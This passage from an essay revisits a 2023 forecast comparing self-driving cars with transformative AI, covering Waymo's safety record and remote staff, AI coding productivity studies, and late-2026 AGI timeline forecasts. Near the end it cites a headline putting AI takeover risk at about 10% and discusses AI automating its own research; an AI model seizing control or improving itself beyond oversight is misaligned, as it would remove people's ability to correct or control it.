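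Another commenter argued that developers can improve a neural network fairly easily by making it bigger, but a network in a car has to run on a chip that the car can power. When a reader doubted that this mattered next to the electric motor, the commenter made a rough estimate. Tesla's chip used 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. That is about two-thirds of 1% of a Model 3's 55-kilowatt-hour battery, which would last about ten hours at 30 miles per hour. The commenter concluded that a chip using ten times the power would cut the car's range by about 6%, and one using a hundred times the power would cripple the car. (On the same figures, the car would lose about 40% of its range.) Money might be the bigger constraint. If a chip cost $5,000, using ten instead of one would add $45,000 to the car's price.

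A third commenter replied that the chips were improving quickly. By this commenter's figures, Tesla's computers had gone from 21 trillion to 216 trillion operations per second, and Musk had said the next one would be about ten times faster again, which would make the total increase about a hundredfold. The car's computer still limits model size, but that limit is rising. It also doesn't apply to AI that runs in a data center, which is a reason to expect the gap to close faster in office work than in cars.

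Patel suggested another reason. Much of the work on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have, so putting AI into a new job might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models already have, because they still make many mistakes.

#### Waymo's safety record and remote staff

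Waymo does seem to have closed the gap with human drivers on the streets where it operates. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers from police reports in the same areas. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figure and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

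The IIHS found something similar in an independent check of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The main limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz noted. So the record shows that AI can drive more safely than people under these conditions, but not that it can drive anywhere a person can.

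The cars also get some human help. Karpathy suspected that companies had only moved the driver out of sight, though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of help per ride even if all the staff were constantly busy. The staff don't drive the cars; they answer questions from the car's software, which can reject their advice.

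These numbers rule out a hidden driver for every car, but they don't show how often the cars need help. When US Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo and six other companies, they all refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. This gives some support to Barak's view, since even a driverless car depends on people for cases it can't handle. It also shows that some driving decisions don't have to be made instantly, because a car can sometimes stop and request help.

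#### More code, but not much more software

The same gap appears in programming when code becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI undetected. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

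| Measure of output | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases is slightly unfair, because only the first figure includes agents that work alone. These agents can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without them, the increase in commits is about 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

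Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple model of this kind, with code *C* and human effort *H* equally important, output is

(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

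If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, tripling the code raises output by 24%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

This is good evidence for Christiano's gap, but it complicates his argument about reliability. People review AI's code partly because they don't trust it enough to release it unchecked, so unreliable AI can still hold back software development by creating more work for reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%.

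Releases are an imperfect measure, since each one may now contain more new features than before. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Most were getting more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and it isn't clear from the data which is true. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

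Barak was right that assistants would come first in programming, but agents that could take on a whole task became widely available in 2025, only about three years after Copilot. These agents also work better in some codebases than others. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

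## The comparison with transformative AI

Christiano ended the post by comparing driverless ride-hailing with transformative AI. He gave transformative AI roughly a 30% chance by July 2033, about the same as he would, in hindsight, have given the ten-city bet. He used the term for systems with as much economic impact as "low-cost simulations of arbitrary human experts," which he thought would be enough to end life as we know it, for better or worse.

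This definition is based on AI's impact rather than on a list of abilities. Christiano said in the comments that he expected systems that meet it to be weaker than human experts in some respects and stronger, faster or cheaper in others. An AI that designed chips a hundred times faster than any engineer might count even if it was a poor trial lawyer. It is less clear whether AI must have had this impact by July 2033 or only be capable of it. Impact could come years after capability, since Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and didn't reach ten cities until 2026. But Christiano described his forecast as a 30% chance of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years, so he probably meant that the effects would be obvious by then.

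Christiano wrote that self-driving cars, and a lifetime of seeing things take surprisingly long, had tempered his forecast, though it had still gone up overall. When he recorded his math bet with Yudkowsky, he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. By 2023 he gave a higher probability to its arriving by 2033.

### More study and more optimistic insiders

Christiano stressed two differences between the forecasts. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about self-driving cars, but thousands of hours thinking about AI and hundreds on forecasting it. Also, people working on self-driving cars tended to think 30% was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected tended to think it was too low.

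One commenter doubted that the hours mattered, because extra effort doesn't help someone who is biased or has a flawed model. This is a fair objection. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Most of these researchers had presumably spent thousands of hours on AI, and if the result holds, their median forecast was still about 28 years too late. But few of them probably spent hundreds of hours on forecasting, so Christiano's preparation may be worth more than theirs.

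Insiders' forecasts may be biased by selection, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it. Christiano then narrowed the group to the people he most respected and thought had the best track records, which also favors optimists, since a decade of rapid progress makes their track records look good. But selection should also make people in the car industry optimistic, and the three he asked were not, so working on a technology doesn't always make people expect it soon.

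Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

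This is decent but not conclusive evidence that insiders knew something, because anyone who always expects rapid progress would also have done well over those 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which are closer to Christiano's definition of transformative AI than benchmark scores are.

Christiano thought the wider machine learning community's views on self-driving cars and transformative AI were similar. The community's forecasts for AI depended heavily on the question. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who on the whole gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 23% by mid-2033, not far below Christiano's figure. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task,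 the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116.

### Gerald's objection: growth matters more than expertise

Gerald, a commenter who had worked on self-driving car software for several years, told Christiano that he was "badly wrong, again." Christiano asked whether 30% was too low or too high, and Gerald answered 90% by July 2033.

Gerald thought the test for AI should be whether it can sustain its own growth, not whether it matches human experts. He compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing once each step produces more than it loses. AI that can run mines, factories and robots only has to build more machines than it wears out, and it can do that while making many mistakes. Most of this work is also easy to check. A robot that installs a solar panel can see whether power flows when the sun is out, while a lawyer who argues one case every six months learns very little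 from each verdict. Cheap simulated experts, by contrast, might run out of customers or face legal barriers.

Christiano accepted that people could still limit this growth. If humans have to do 5% of the work, output can grow until everyone willing to work is busy with that 5%. Output would then be 20 times what the same people could produce alone, which would still transform the economy.

Christiano replied that he agreed AI didn't have to match experts in every field, since his threshold was about impact. The two also disagreed less than their estimates of 90% and 30% imply, because Gerald counted earlier stages as transformative, including the point at which AI services earn more than they cost. An AI industry could be profitable and still fall far short of what Christiano had in mind. Gerald thought the full version, in which machines can do nearly all the work of making more machines,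 would probably not arrive before 2033.

Robotics has progressed more slowly than Gerald's argument requires. In a November 2026 debate, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that within the next year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Running a mine would require much more capable robots.

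But Christiano now worries about a similar process inside AI companies. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that once AI fully automates AI research, better algorithms mean more and better automated researchers, who can improve the algorithms again. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This process would require AI to match experts in only one field, so Gerald seems to have been right about the importance of self-sustaining growth, even if it starts with software rather than robots.

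The commenter who blamed the lost car bets on inexperience also suspected that Christiano had overcorrected by applying a beginner's correction to a subject he knew well. Christiano had called the correction small. If it had been as large as his correction to the car forecast, which cut the odds by nearly a factor of three, his 30% forecast would have been about 54% without it. The suspicion seems more plausible now than in 2023 because Christiano has since moved a long way toward a higher forecast.

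### Do missing robotaxis count against general AI?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from self-driving cars. In December 2023 a skeptic argued that driving requires much less intelligence than general AI, so if general AI were coming by 2030 or 2035, cars should already have Level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere a typical person can. No company had reached that level.

This argument is reasonable in form, but its strength depends on how sure we are that driving comes first. Suppose someone thinks Level 5 had a 50% chance of still being unsolved in 2023 if general AI is coming by 2035, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Since Level 5 was still unsolved in 2023, a 30% forecast for general AI by 2035 should fall to 19%. If the 50% were 85% instead, the forecast should fall only to 29%.

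One reply was that people who knew generative AI already knew it was unreliable, so they learned nothing new from the lack of self-driving cars. Another was that a new branch of AI could grow from almost nothing in the 12 years to 2035. Twelve years before that reply, in December 2011, neural networks were a neglected field and researchers had not yet published AlexNet, the image recognition system that made them popular. The person who made this point said it was a reason to avoid confident skepticism, but did not think it was a reason to expect general AI by 2035.

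Someone also pointed out that self-driving cars were already safer than human drivers. The skeptic replied that a car can be safe without being competent, as a parked car is. The point is fair for Waymo, whose cars stay inside mapped areas.

By late 2025 the skeptic was arguing that robotaxi deployment was at about the same level as five or even ten years earlier, and put the probability of general AI before 2033 at well under 0.1%. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's growth from 2,000 cars in August 2025 to more than 4,000 by September 2026. But the skeptic is right that the numbers are tiny. The US has about 280 million registered vehicles, or about 70,000 for every Waymo car. If Waymo's fleet kept doubling about every 13 months, it would take about ten years to reach 1% of that total.

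The rollout shows that self-driving advanced slowly but did not stall, and Level 5 remains unsolved. AI's progress in mathematics is stronger evidence against the argument that a lack of robotaxis means general AI is far off. That argument assumes AI will learn to drive long before it can reason like an expert. Without that assumption, a lack of robotaxis is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive.

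### Christiano's later forecasts

In *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 interview recorded three months after the post, Patel asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Christiano said 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but warned that he hadn't revisited these numbers for six to nine months. He thought human-level AI would have to come two or three years before AI that could build a Dyson sphere. If the gap is two years, his 2033 forecast for transformative AI corresponds to a Dyson sphere forecast for mid-2035, and a straight line between his two numbers gives 29% for that date. So the two forecasts agree, although the Dyson sphere forecast sounds far more extreme.

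He also explained why his estimate wasn't higher. He thought companies might scale up GPT-4's effective training compute about 100,000-fold and still have only a 50% chance of building a system smart enough to replace human workers. If they did build one, he saw a 50% chance that it would need a lot of extra work before it was useful in most jobs, partly because models don't learn on the job as people do. He admitted that numbers like these implied a probability closer to 60% by 2040 than 40%, and he didn't know which he would endorse on reflection.

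By September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, Christiano thought the full automation of AI research could easily take "anywhere from several months to several years." Two months later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within one year if AI development didn't slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, but he is now an insider, so the worry about selection applies to him too.

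A 30% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 3.5% a year, so a one-third chance in a single year is almost ten times as high. If Christiano had learned nothing since 2023, his forecast for July 2033 should have fallen to about 21%, because more than three of the ten years had passed without transformative AI.

The new forecast isn't directly comparable with the old one. Superintelligence requires more ability than transformative AI, but it could exist for a while before it had much economic impact. The new forecast also assumes that nobody slows down, and Christiano wants companies to slow down. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the old forecast of 30% by 2033. Even if the chance were one-third in the first year and then halved every year that superintelligence didn't arrive, the total by July 2033 would be about 53%.

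Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, the year of the car bets.

### Other forecasts in late 2026

Other people have also shortened their timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over three months, after watching AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check and considering what that meant for AI research.

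The table compares his forecast with several others. The views of DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg come from The Free Press Journal's *“It's Soon”* (October 2026) and Digg's *Shane Legg gives “Minimal AGI” before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo was Erdil's opponent in the November debate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his forecast in another interview with Patel. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

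| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI," which can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 |
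| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Greenblatt | AI better than humans at any job it tries | Median of about 2033 |

Greenblatt's forecast is probably the easiest to compare with Christiano's from 2023, because it gives even odds for about the same year and a milestone at least as demanding. Erdil is the most cautious forecaster in the table, but a straight line from his 20% to his 2040 median gives roughly 32% by mid-2033, although the two events aren't quite the same. The AI researchers Christiano most respected thought his 30% was too low in 2023, and by late 2026 it was close to Erdil's view, though everyone in the table thinks about AGI for a living.

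OpenAI's own figures show how uneven progress is. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

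Doubling the success rate on single tasks increases the success rate on longer projects by a larger factor. If a project needs four such tasks and any failure ruins it, the agents' chance of finishing it unaided rose 16-fold, from 0.3% to about 4%, but they would still nearly always need help. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% success rate is not the share of all research that AI can do.

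Christiano's definition covers *arbitrary* experts, and most experts don't do AI research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied to a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. He thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". His forecast for 2030 depends on AI automating AI research first, then using that progress to master everything else.
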